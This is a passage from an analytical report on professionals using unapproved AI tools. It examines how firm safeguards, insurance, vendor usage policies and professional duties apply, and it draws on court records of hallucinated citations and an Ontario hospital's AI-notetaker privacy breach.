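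The estate agency has the least reason to take part, because the results could document rule-breaking that it has a legal duty to prevent. Researchers would probably have to withhold individual answers from the agency and report only averages across many offices.

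## How unapproved use gets past a firm's safeguards

A mistake or leak normally has to get past several safeguards before it reaches a client. Firms check products before buying them, agree terms with suppliers, monitor their computers, review each other's work, keep records, ask clients' permission and buy insurance. Most of these safeguards work properly only if somebody at the firm knows which tools people use. When a lawyer or nurse uses a chatbot that nobody else knows about, some of them fail and others weaken.

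### Purchasing review

Buying an AI tool for a hospital can involve a lot of checking. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the notes. A hospital or GP practice in England must appoint a clinical safety officer, list the ways the scribe could harm patients, assess the data risks and train its staff. It should find out whether the product records in the background, how long the supplier keeps the audio and whether clinicians can correct the transcript. It should also confirm that the scribe works for patients with different accents, and keep auditing its accuracy once it is in use.

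These safeguards begin when someone asks to buy a tool, and a free account requires no purchase. In June 2025, NHS England's chief clinical information officer told NHS bodies to stop dealing with AI scribe suppliers that did not meet its standards. In his letter, quoted in Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*, he wrote that clinicians were still widely using such products, some as free trials. The later guidance explicitly excludes people who use unauthorised apps outside their organisation's supervision.

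Those people can rely only on their own judgement and any public list of products they can find. Ontario MD, which helps the province's doctors with technology, publishes a list of approved AI scribe suppliers, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a survey in which about a third of physicians wanted help finding and vetting AI products. But the usefulness of a list depends on how its products are checked. Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's registry, and NHS England checks only that they have completed the requirements, leaving each hospital or practice to assess the products.

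### Contract terms on client data

A business contract lets a firm decide in advance what the AI company may do with client data, and an administrator can apply the same privacy settings to every account. Sid Yenamandra, who runs a cybersecurity company for investment advisers, says in InvestmentNews' *AI meeting notetakers spark hidden compliance risks for RIAs* (2026) that many team plans can be set so that the model won't remember the data people share. He exaggerates when he says of the free versions that "it's all out there", since they also have privacy terms, but the firm has no say in those terms and can't see which settings the user chose.

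*AI in the Practice*, a note for law firms from the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that client facts may no longer be confidential once a lawyer pastes them into a tool that trains on user input. A British tribunal has treated this as a breach of confidentiality.

Privacy law still applies when there is no contract, but it mostly helps after the data has left the firm. *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* (Scassa) gives the example of Ontario's health privacy law, which forbids using patients' records to train an outside company's AI without the patients' express consent. Removing names is not enough, because a rare diagnosis and a date might still identify someone. A hospital can ask a supplier how it uses records before signing a contract, but it can't do so when it doesn't know that a doctor has a personal account, and it may still have to answer to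 the regulator.

### Monitoring

Monitoring is the only one of these safeguards meant to find tools the firm doesn't know about. Many organisations use data loss prevention software, which raises an alert when somebody sends sensitive material outside. In the Australian interviews, one organisation had more than 1,300 alerts in a month, or about 60 per working day, and somebody has to work out which ones matter. Only one of the 27 organisations Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied reported seeing no unapproved AI use. It had blocked public chatbots early on, which may have stopped the use or only hidden it.

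Monitoring works only on devices, accounts and networks that the firm controls. Several managers preferred monitoring use and talking to staff over blocking the tools, because they expected a ban to push staff onto personal devices. Even when they could see that people were using a chatbot, they often didn't know what for. An upload could be a lunch menu or a client's medical history, and the firm may have to ask the employee which it was.

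### Supervisors' review of work

A partner's review still offers some protection, because she can catch an invented case in a junior lawyer's brief without knowing where it came from. But she would probably check more carefully if she knew a chatbot had written the first draft. People tend to look up every citation in work they distrust, and to concentrate on the argument when they trust the colleague who wrote it. Gallagher notes that the supervising partner who signs off carries the liability, so she may have to answer for a tool she has never heard of.

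Reviewers also need enough experience to notice what is wrong. An account executive with 31 years in insurance told Cake & Arrow that agents must be able to sense when an AI tool's answer is wrong. According to Risk & Insurance, another veteran called new agents' reliance on AI "an E&O claim waiting to happen", meaning a claim on the firm's professional insurance. A supervisor could make up for a new agent's inexperience, but only in work the supervisor sees. Nobody reviews what an agent tells a client over the phone after asking a chatbot whether a policy covers flooding.

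### Record-keeping

Records let a firm show later why a professional gave particular advice, and US law requires financial firms to keep many of them. In Advisor Perspectives, Dan Zimon, who builds tools for documenting advisers' decisions, gives the example of an adviser who asks ChatGPT to test a recommendation that a client move her retirement savings. The exchange stays under a login that the firm does not control, so if the client complains, the firm has the recommendation but may not have the reasoning.

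Zimon suggests keeping a one-page record of each recommendation that an adviser makes with AI, with the question the adviser asked, the tool's suggestion, the risks found on review, any risk the adviser overrode and why, and a dated sign-off. He has a commercial interest in documentation, but this page needs no special software. If a firm bans AI entirely, however, an adviser who writes the page is admitting a breach, so a ban that people ignore is likely to leave fewer records than a permissive policy.

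### Client consent

A client who knows about a tool can refuse it. The New York City Bar Association's ethics committee concluded in December 2025 that lawyers must get a client's consent before using AI to record or summarise their conversations, according to *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6* (2025), a summary by the legal software company Ezel. The law firm Mills & Reeve says clinicians in England must mention an AI scribe at the start of each appointment and give the patient a clear chance to object.

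A firm can put a request for the client's consent to recording in its standard letters and scripts, but only for tools it has approved. For any other tool, the professional has to ask the client directly. The client may well want to know who will hold the recording and for how long, and a professional who hasn't vetted the tool probably won't know.

2Civility, a website on lawyers' professional conduct, warns that clients who know about a recording may withhold sensitive details that matter to their case. A lawyer who expects a client to hold back or refuse has a reason not to mention the recording, and a client who doesn't know about it can't object.

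### Errors-and-omissions insurance

Errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance covers legal costs and damages when a professional's mistake harms a client, in principle regardless of which tool caused it. Insurance Insider US reported in May 2026 that most E&O policies still did not mention AI, so they may well pay for an AI error like any other. Brokers told the publication that this was unlikely to last. They had already seen sweeping AI exclusions on some policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, though these were not yet widespread.

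The insurer Berkley wrote one of the broadest AI exclusions. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that the exclusion extends to a firm's failure to spot AI content from a third party, and to the firm's own AI policies and procedures. The wording makes no exception for use that the firm had forbidden, so a firm with a strict ban could lose its cover for a claim because one associate used an AI tool through a personal account.

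Insurance Journal also describes three standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers have been asking US state regulators for permission to use. Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt them. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover injury, property damage and some complaints about advertising, so they would rarely affect a claim about bad advice. But they could affect an estate agent whose AI-written advertisement copied somebody else's work.

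An insurance policy without an AI exclusion may still not pay, because using an AI tool may fall outside the policy's definition of a professional service, according to the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine. Gallagher says most professional policies don't explicitly address client data pasted into AI tools, so coverage for confidentiality breaches is also uncertain.

Insurers increasingly ask about AI before they offer cover. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that seven of 13 insurers of American lawyers had seen more AI-related claims over the past year, and that many already ask law firms extra questions about AI risk. If a managing partner wrongly believes that she knows about all the AI tools her firm uses, like most leaders in the Access Legal survey, the insurer might later use her answers to dispute a claim.

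Policyholders have some protection because American courts read exclusions narrowly. United Policyholders, a consumer group, argues that a firm might defeat even a clearly worded AI exclusion if enforcing it would remove nearly all the cover the firm had paid for. But the firm would have to take its insurer to court to find out, while the client's claim was still pending.

### The AI companies' own rules

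Someone who opens a personal account also agrees to the AI company's rules. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has required a qualified person to review AI-generated legal, medical or financial advice before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the advice and hold any licence the law requires, and remains responsible for its accuracy. The individual must also be told that AI helped to produce the advice. An accountant who prepares a tax return with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, would have to review it and tell the client that AI helped, even on a personal account.

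The requirement does not cover internal drafting, research or summaries that are not themselves the advice. A lawyer can therefore summarise a client's file with Claude without triggering it, even though the file is what the client would least want leaked. The policy's separate ban on sharing personal information without consent might cover this.

OpenAI has narrowed its rule on professional advice. An earlier version, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, barred users from providing tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply that condition to people who build or offer AI tools that give others such advice. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a patient isn't building a tool, so the condition no longer seems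 to apply to her. OpenAI still requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in fields such as medicine, law, insurance and housing, and it tells users that its rules do not replace their professional duties.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as healthcare, finance and law unless a human supervises them. In a July 2025 copy of its generative AI terms, Google tells users not to rely on the service for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice.

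These rules make sense if a competent professional checks the chatbot's answers before they reach the client. AI companies can suspend accounts that break the rules, but they have little evidence of whether a user has a licence or reads the answers before passing them on. They also can't tell whether the user's employer has approved the product. The AI company therefore relies on the professional to check the output, while the firm relies on its purchasing review to keep out bad tools. A professional who uses an unapproved tool has skipped that review, yet the AI company still relies on her to check the output. If she turned to the chatbot because of an impossible caseload, she may have little time to vet the tool or check its answers.

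### An AI notetaker in a hospital meeting

On 23 September 2024, doctors at a hospital in Ontario met online to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool, joined the call and recorded it without notice. It then emailed participants a summary and access to the transcript, which contained the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes how an AI tool joined a hospital meeting through a doctor who no longer worked there. He had used his personal email address for the meetings, against hospital policy. When he left in June 2023, nobody removed him from the invitation, so it stayed in his personal calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device. The tool had access to his calendar, found the meeting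 link and joined.

Almost every safeguard failed. The hospital found out about the recording only because the tool had emailed the participants. It had never approved Otter.ai and had no contract with the company, so it asked the doctor to request deletion of the recording, and he did not respond. The regulator said the hospital, as custodian of the information, should have contacted Otter.ai itself. The doctor's privacy training, in 2021 and 2022, had not covered AI. The patients could not have consented, because nobody in the meeting had invited the tool. On 17 December, 12 weeks after the recording, the hospital wrote to five of the seven patients, as the other two had died.

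The summary also went to an email list of 65 people. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

This was an unusual case of unapproved use, since the account holder no longer worked at the hospital and may not have known that the tool would attend. Scassa notes that people do not always know the default settings of such tools. The hospital has since blocked AI scribes such as Otter.ai on its premises, but that would probably not have stopped a tool running on a former doctor's own device. The regulator's advice to use a virtual lobby, where the host admits each participant, would have been more effective. A lobby works even against a tool that the hospital has never heard of, because the host needs to know only who belongs in the meeting.

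An online meeting's lobby does not protect in-person conversations. The North Carolina Bar Association's *AI in Client Meetings* (2026) notes that AI notetakers now come as pens and lapel buttons as well as software.

### Advisers' and lawyers' notetakers

Financial advisers usually invite the AI notetaker themselves. The problem is often the summary it emails to everyone on the call, including the client. Leila Shaver, whose law firm advises investment advisers on compliance, told a conference that such an email becomes both a business record and an official communication to the client. If the notetaker writes that a client wants to take more risk when she asked for less, the firm has sent her that mistake in writing.

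Shaver advises switching off the automatic emails and having a person review each summary. A firm that has approved a notetaker can make both steps part of setting it up. If an adviser uses a personal account, the steps happen only if the adviser thinks of them. The firm may then have a faulty summary in its email archive, while the recording that would show the mistake is in an account the firm can't open.

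A transcript can also be used against a lawyer's client. According to the ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*, sharing an AI tool's notes could end attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer out of court. The tool also writes down jokes and careless remarks that a human notetaker would leave out, and the other side may be entitled to see them. A law firm that knows about the tool can decide which meetings are too sensitive for it.

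### AI features inside approved software

Notetakers also appear as an option in video-call software, which a firm may have approved years before the option existed. In the Australian interviews, managers complained that suppliers mentioned new AI features only in small print, and that security teams had to catch up while staff tried them out. In these cases, the purchasing review covered the software before the AI features were added.

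The monitoring software may not help, because staff are using a program they are supposed to use. One manager described an AI tool that revealed a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule, by combining information the user was technically allowed to see. A law firm that leaves old client files open to all its staff could have the same problem once an AI assistant can search them.

NHS England asks organisations to review every change in what an AI scribe does, because a new function can change its legal status. A scribe that only writes up consultations may need less regulation than one that suggests diagnoses. A clinician can also cause such a change by accident, because typing an extra instruction may produce an answer that goes beyond the product's intended purpose.

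Firms are still better protected here than when staff use personal accounts, because they have a contract, even if it doesn't mention the new feature, and a supplier they can contact. Some of the Australian organisations had switched off high-risk features and left the rest of the software in use, which a firm can't do with an employee's personal account.

### Contractors and sole practitioners

An agent who works as an independent contractor on a personal laptop is harder to protect than an employee. The brokerage may never see most of the agent's emails, let alone what the agent types into a chatbot. A sole practitioner has no brokerage. The table compares the safeguards that remain when each of them uses a consumer account that nobody else has checked.

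| Safeguard | Employee on the firm's laptop | Contractor on a personal laptop | Sole practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing review | None for this tool | None for this tool | Whatever the practitioner does |
| Contract on client data | Consumer terms only | Consumer terms only | Consumer terms only |
| Monitoring | May show visits to AI services | Covers only the firm's own accounts | None |
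| Supervisor's review | Work that needs sign-off | Often only listings and contracts | None |
| Records | Finished work, without the prompts | Some finished work may be missing too | Whatever the practitioner keeps |
| Client consent | Firm's standard wording doesn't cover the tool | Same | Practitioner can ask directly |
| E&O insurance | Depends on the policy's AI wording | Also depends on whether the firm's policy covers contractors | Depends on the practitioner's own policy |

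A brokerage could narrow the gap by giving contractors accounts on a tool it has vetted, but it still would not see what they do elsewhere.

A sole practitioner chooses her own tools, writes the client letters and fills in the insurance forms, so no colleague can make those documents untrue by secretly using a chatbot. But if she misjudges a tool, nobody is likely to notice before a client does. Her insurer's renewal form may be the only time in the year that anyone else asks which AI tools she uses. NHS England said in a 2025 letter, as reported by Patient Safety Learning, that liability for a scribe that doesn't meet its standards would fall on the hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician. For a clinician who works alone, the last two are the same person.

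## What goes wrong, and whether approved tools prevent it

An unvetted AI tool can harm a client by putting false content into the work or by passing the client's private documents to a company that never agreed to protect them. False content is far better documented, because lawyers file their work in court and their opponents have good reason to check it. Approving a tool protects private documents much better than it prevents false content, though firms hope it will do both.

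### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. Most entries concern invented cases, and others false quotations or real rulings that don't say what the filing claims. Charlotin usually includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, though he makes some exceptions. The database held 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. By late November it held 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

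The number of new cases may have started to fall. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he mostly credits better AI models and tools. But the figures for American lawyers showed no fall by the autumn. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports that the database held 256 entries from 2026 involving them on 27 July. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 361 by 12 October. That is about 1.2 new entries a day up to late July and 1.4 a day afterwards, though some of the later ones were probably older decisions that Charlotin found late. A difference in method is unlikely to explain the increase, since the two sources' counts for 2025 are almost identical, at 208 and 207.

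Most of the people caught are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cheong and colleagues cite worldwide figures from April 2026 that show a similar split and also include 16 judges. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors.

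US federal courts receive about 300,000 new civil suits and 42,000 appeals a year, and people without lawyers file about a third of them, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* ("pro se" means representing oneself). If state courts are similar, people without lawyers appear in the database roughly three times as often per case filed as lawyers do. A licence, or the training behind it, therefore seems to offer some protection.

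The database is also small compared with the number of lawsuits. Langham counted 668 American entries for 2026 by late July, a rate of about 1,170 a year. Even if all of them came from federal courts, that would be about one for every 290 new federal cases, and many came from state courts. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two Californian counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". He has developed a citation checker, so he would gain from saying the opposite.

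The true number of errors is certainly higher, because the database includes only those that a judge noticed and wrote about. A judge may ignore an invented case that makes no difference to the result, and a real case that a lawyer has misdescribed is much harder to spot than an invented one. Charlotin also doesn't record whether a firm had approved the tool, so the database can't show how much of the harm comes from unapproved use.

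### Small firms and the tools they name

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to find out which lawyers were getting caught. The analysis covers 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms involved, 65 (50.4%) were sole practitioners, 51 (39.5%) had between 2 and 25 lawyers, only 11 were larger, and two were government offices. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one with four cases within 30 days.

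These figures don't show that small firms are more careless, because most American firms are small. To compare them with larger firms, we would need their share of court filings, which neither Pfefferkorn nor Charlotin gives. If sole practitioners and small firms make 90% of filings, then their 90% share of the cases is what we should expect. If they make 60%, each of their filings is six times as likely as a larger firm's to contain something invented.

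Mistakes by small firms may also be more likely to be caught. In 56% of Pfefferkorn's cases the side that was suing made the mistake, and in 31% the defence did. A sole practitioner who sues a large company probably faces a legal team with time to look up every citation. Large firms can also have staff check citations before filing, and mistakes caught then never become public.

Even if small firms make more errors per filing, competition may not be the reason. Sole practitioners have to win their own clients, which fits the competition explanation, but they also have no colleague to check their drafts. Pfefferkorn emphasises overwork and a lack of support staff.

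The record named the AI tool in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw products in six and Lexis products in three, and some cases involved several tools. In Vaquill's later and larger count, only 117 of the 587 entries for American lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or one of its models, and 30 to 40 mention a product made for lawyers.

ChatGPT's lead in the database may only reflect its popularity. In the State Bar of Texas survey, about twice as many AI users had ChatGPT as had the most popular specialist tool. If specialist tools were much safer, they should appear in the database less often than their popularity suggests, but they don't seem to. This is weak evidence, because four out of five entries name no tool, and a lawyer apologising to a judge may be more willing to name a respectable product than a free chatbot.

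Some errors come from tools used for tasks other than research. Social Science Space (2026) notes that the proofreading program Grammarly appears among the tools. In a Kentucky federal case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer had already found his cases and asked ChatGPT only to highlight the favourable arguments in them, but the entry still records three invented cases.

### Client papers in a public chatbot

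The best-known British ruling on AI and confidentiality, the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), began with an invented case. "UK" is an anonymous person appealing against an immigration decision. Lawyers usually call the ruling *Munir*, after the applicant in a second case that the judges considered with it. The judges dated the ruling November 2025, and the Law Gazette reports that it came out on 19 February 2026.

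In the first case, an immigration adviser had cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision, using the reference number of an equal pay case. He first denied using AI, and later guessed that he had clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search by mistake. When the judges asked how else he used AI, he said he had pasted emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve the wording and uploaded Home Office decision letters for it to summarise. He now accepted that this was a data breach and said he would tell the clients and two regulators.

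His firm already had a policy that banned AI for legal arguments but allowed it for "administrative tasks such as summarising decision letters". The policy was meant to keep invented law out of court, but it permitted the one use that exposed clients' papers. Because the firm had approved this use of an unvetted tool, a survey about unapproved use would not have captured it.

The judges said that uploading such letters to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" puts them "on the internet in the public domain". In their view, this breaches confidentiality and gives up legal privilege, the British equivalent of attorney-client privilege. They said closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot can summarise documents without these risks.

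Lawyers have reason to take the warning seriously, but it did not resolve a dispute about privilege. The judges were deciding whether to report the adviser to his regulators, and the Home Office was not asking to see the letters. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* describes the ruling as the first comment by an English court or tribunal on privilege and public AI tools. It also points out that ChatGPT is not open source, which matters because a lawyer can run an open-source model on her own computer without sending the client's papers to anyone.

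"Public domain" is also a hard description to defend. A letter in a ChatGPT account is stored on OpenAI's computers, where a stranger can't find it with a search engine. Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, argues that the technical facts should change how barristers read the ruling. A lawyer who gives a client's letter to an outside company on consumer terms may well have breached confidentiality, but that doesn't necessarily make the letter public or allow the other side to read it.

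Access Legal's press release, on Legal Support Network, goes further than the judges did. It says the ruling confirmed that such use "permanently" waives privilege, a word the judges did not use. An article on Chambers, a legal directory, compares *Munir* with *Heppner*, an American ruling that documents a client had made himself with AI had never been privileged. The article suggests the result might have been different if his lawyer had directed him to use the tool.

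The uploads in *Munir* came to light only because the judges were asking about a false citation. Opponents gain by exposing an invented case, but they can't see what a lawyer types into a chatbot, and the client usually can't either. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to whether false citations or uploads of client documents are more common. The ruling doesn't mention any client who lost money or a case because of the uploads, or any stranger who read the letters. But a letter refusing asylum may describe what somebody fled from, and few clients would want their lawyer to risk exposing that to save half an hour.

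### Why there are fewer cases in other professions

An estate agent's false listing or a broker's wrong answer about flood cover enters Charlotin's database only if someone sues and the false content becomes an issue in the case. Other professions mostly appear when their members give evidence. A German court in Darmstadt, for example, cut an expert's fee to zero after finding fabricated material. Langham counted four experts among the American entries for 2025 and two for 2026.

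Mistakes in these trades are usually settled in private. A buyer who discovers that the boat slip doesn't exist may ask for a lower price, and neither side has much reason to find out which program wrote the listing. A client whose insurance claim fails may never learn that the broker asked a chatbot what the policy covered. The professionals' insurers could learn about such cases from claims, but claims files are private. The insurers who reported more AI-related claims in the EPIC survey all insured lawyers.

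Most well-documented harm comes from law because errors there become public. The shortage of known cases among estate agents, insurance brokers and financial advisers does not show that their AI tools make fewer mistakes, or that fewer of these professionals paste client papers into them.

### Whether specialist tools make fewer errors

Many firms approve AI products made for their profession because they expect them to be more accurate than ChatGPT. Specialist legal research tools search a library of real legal documents before they answer. In the best-known test of these tools, Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that they hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. According to Pfefferkorn, the test covered Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and companies had advertised such products as "hallucination-free".

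Magesh and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4, which hallucinated more often than the specialist tools. The claim that specialist tools are safer therefore had some truth, but even the one that hallucinated least gave a false answer about one time in six. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times and the legal publishers have updated their products, so the gap may be quite different now.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether general chatbots are improving. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations were false with the GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% with the best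 GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but 6.57% were false with GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

The average document had about 11 citations. If a lawyer files documents with ten citations each, and every citation has the same chance of being false, about one document in nine would contain at least one invented or mismatched case at GPT-4o's rate, and about half would at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in a few bad documents, which would lower both shares. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

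The 6.57% for ChatGPT and the 17% for a legal research tool measure different things, so they don't show that ChatGPT is more accurate. Liu and colleagues calculated the share of citations that were false, and they didn't count real cases that fail to support the argument. Magesh and colleagues used a broader test, the share of answers with a false or unsupported statement. Neither study gave the same questions to current versions of both kinds of tool. Liu and colleagues' results also go only to late 2025, so they don't contradict Charlotin's view that the models of 2026 have improved.

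Court records confirm that specialist tools still cause problems. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an October 2026 case in which the person responsible for a set of filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Vaquill reports that in April, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The judges in *Munir*, by contrast, praised legal AI programs in the hands of trained professionals and demanded rigorous checks only for "non-specialist AI". The American court's warning fits the test results better.

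There is less evidence from medicine here, but it points the same way. A CBC news item from May 2026, reposted on home.social's *#aihallucinations* page, reports that an audit of AI note-taking tools intended for Ontario doctors found incorrect and incomplete information and some hallucinations. The item links the audit to the province's process for buying such tools, a stage when buyers should be looking for errors. It gives no error rate or comparison with a consumer chatbot, so it shows only that a tool built for doctors can also get a patient's notes wrong.

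### What vetting improves

Vetting makes the clearest difference to how data is handled, because the firm gets a business contract instead of consumer terms. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says the two can differ a good deal even for the same tool. A firm therefore can't judge from the brand name alone whether a tool is safe for client papers, although the judges in *Munir* named ChatGPT as unsafe and Copilot as safe.

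The table shows what a client gains when a professional uses a vetted tool through the firm's account, and what can still go wrong.

| | What vetting adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Client data | A contract that limits what the AI company may do with it | Staff enter papers that the firm's policy forbids, or use a personal account |
| Records | Prompts and answers that the firm can retrieve | Nobody looks at them until a client complains |
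| Accountability | A supplier with agreed duties, and a person at the firm who approved the tool | The supplier may accept little liability, and the professional still answers for the work |
| Accuracy | Knowledge of the tool's weak points, if the firm tested it | The tool still makes errors, and only someone who checks the source will find them |

Testing can improve accuracy if the firm rejects the worst products and tells staff where the others go wrong. But approval may also make people check less. Suppose a consumer chatbot invents six of every 100 citations, and a wary lawyer catches 90% of the false ones. On average, 0.6 false citations per 100 would reach the court. Now suppose an approved tool invents only three per 100, but the lawyer trusts it and catches only 70% of them. On average, 0.9 would reach the court, 50% more than with the chatbot. These numbers are made up, and nobody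 in the cases above measured how carefully lawyers check different tools, but the example illustrates why a firm needs to know how its staff behave with a tool as well as how often the tool is wrong.

Policies and training don't guarantee that people check AI output. The Small Firm Brief, a newsletter for lawyers, reports that the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for fabricated citations in an emergency motion. The firm already had an AI policy, two compulsory training modules and a written instruction to verify everything. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) also mentions hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. Deadlines probably matter, and an emergency motion leaves less time for checking than most filings.

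A list of approved tools also does little to stop people from using AI without knowing it. The solicitor in the second *Munir* case told the judges that his staff had no means of using AI at the firm. The judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. They had asked Google's AI about the invented case from the first appeal, and it named different panels of judges depending on how they worded the question. Each panel was plausible because its members could have been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time.

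*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that compare citations with real court records. A sole practitioner can use them without buying a legal database. They are best at catching citations to cases that don't exist. Hicks warns that AI also makes arguments that quietly hurt the client, and checking citations can't reveal those.

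Liu and colleagues tested how well AI could do the checking. They planted errors in extracts from real appeal briefs written before 2022, and added some errors that AI models had made. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. That share would be even smaller in a real brief, where errors are rarer. A lawyer would have to look up each flagged case herself, losing some of the time she hoped to save by using AI.

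## The response that relies on existing duties

Many regulators and professional associations think their existing rules are enough. A lawyer must keep clients' secrets, know enough to do the work properly and answer for what assistants produce, and none of these duties has an exception for chatbots. On this view, an estate agent who advertises a boat slip that doesn't exist has misdescribed the property, and a doctor who pastes a patient's history into a consumer account has disclosed it to an outside company. The regulator only has to explain how the existing rules apply and enforce them.

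The main attraction is that general duties apply to every tool. A list of forbidden products doesn't cover new ones, and a rule about buying software doesn't cover free accounts. A duty of confidentiality covers both, as well as a file left on a train, and it also binds brokers who work alone.

General duties also go out of date more slowly, partly because they don't depend on a definition of AI, whose name can even change. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to call it "super intelligence", and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, now does so, according to Hunter (2026), *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*. The wording of the duty to protect clients' information has not changed since the order.

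Existing duties are vague. A duty of competence requires a lawyer to understand a tool but does not specify which questions she should ask about it, so professional bodies have published more detailed guidance.

### Lawyers and Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of US lawyers, writes model rules of conduct that most states have adopted with changes. State courts and the bars that act for them, not the ABA, have the power to discipline lawyers. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that the opinion draws on many of the same rules as earlier guidance from bar regulators in California, Florida, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and elsewhere.

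The committee expects lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and can't do, and to keep it up to date, but not to become AI experts. How carefully they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants a summary of a contract she has already read can check the output less carefully than one who asks for case law she has never seen.

The part on confidentiality matters most for consumer accounts. A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. She has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what she would enter and how it might reach other people. She also has to read the tool's terms and privacy policy, or ask someone who has. A sole practitioner would therefore breach the duty if she pasted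 a client's letter into a free chatbot that trains on users' text without asking the client. If she had switched the training off, it would be less clear whether she had breached it, because the consent requirement depends on whether the tool learns from the text.

Partners and managers must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff follow them. The committee also concluded that a lawyer who charges by the hour and spends 15 minutes getting a tool to draft a pleading may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time she takes to review the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. She therefore profits from the tool only if she fills the saved time with other work, which gives her another reason to look for clients.

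Guidance can become outdated even when the underlying duty stays the same. The ABA committee suggested that a tool designed for legal work might need less independent checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. That advice now looks risky, because specialist research tools gave false answers at least one time in six when researchers tested them. Ethics committees in Texas and Oregon published their own opinions in early 2025 and reached much the same conclusions as the ABA. A lawyer licensed in several states may have to read several opinions, which generally don't identify safe products.

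### Doctors, therapists, accountants and insurance agents

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, took a similar position in 2024. It holds doctors responsible for how they use AI and for any harm that results, and it expects a doctor who follows a tool's suggestion to be able to explain why. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a clinic also needs a contract with any company that handles patient records on its behalf, whether or not AI is involved. Consumer accounts generally come without one, so a therapist who pastes session notes into a personal chatbot account to summarize them probably breaks the law. The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance also advises psychologists to seek patients' informed consent and to check what the tool produces.

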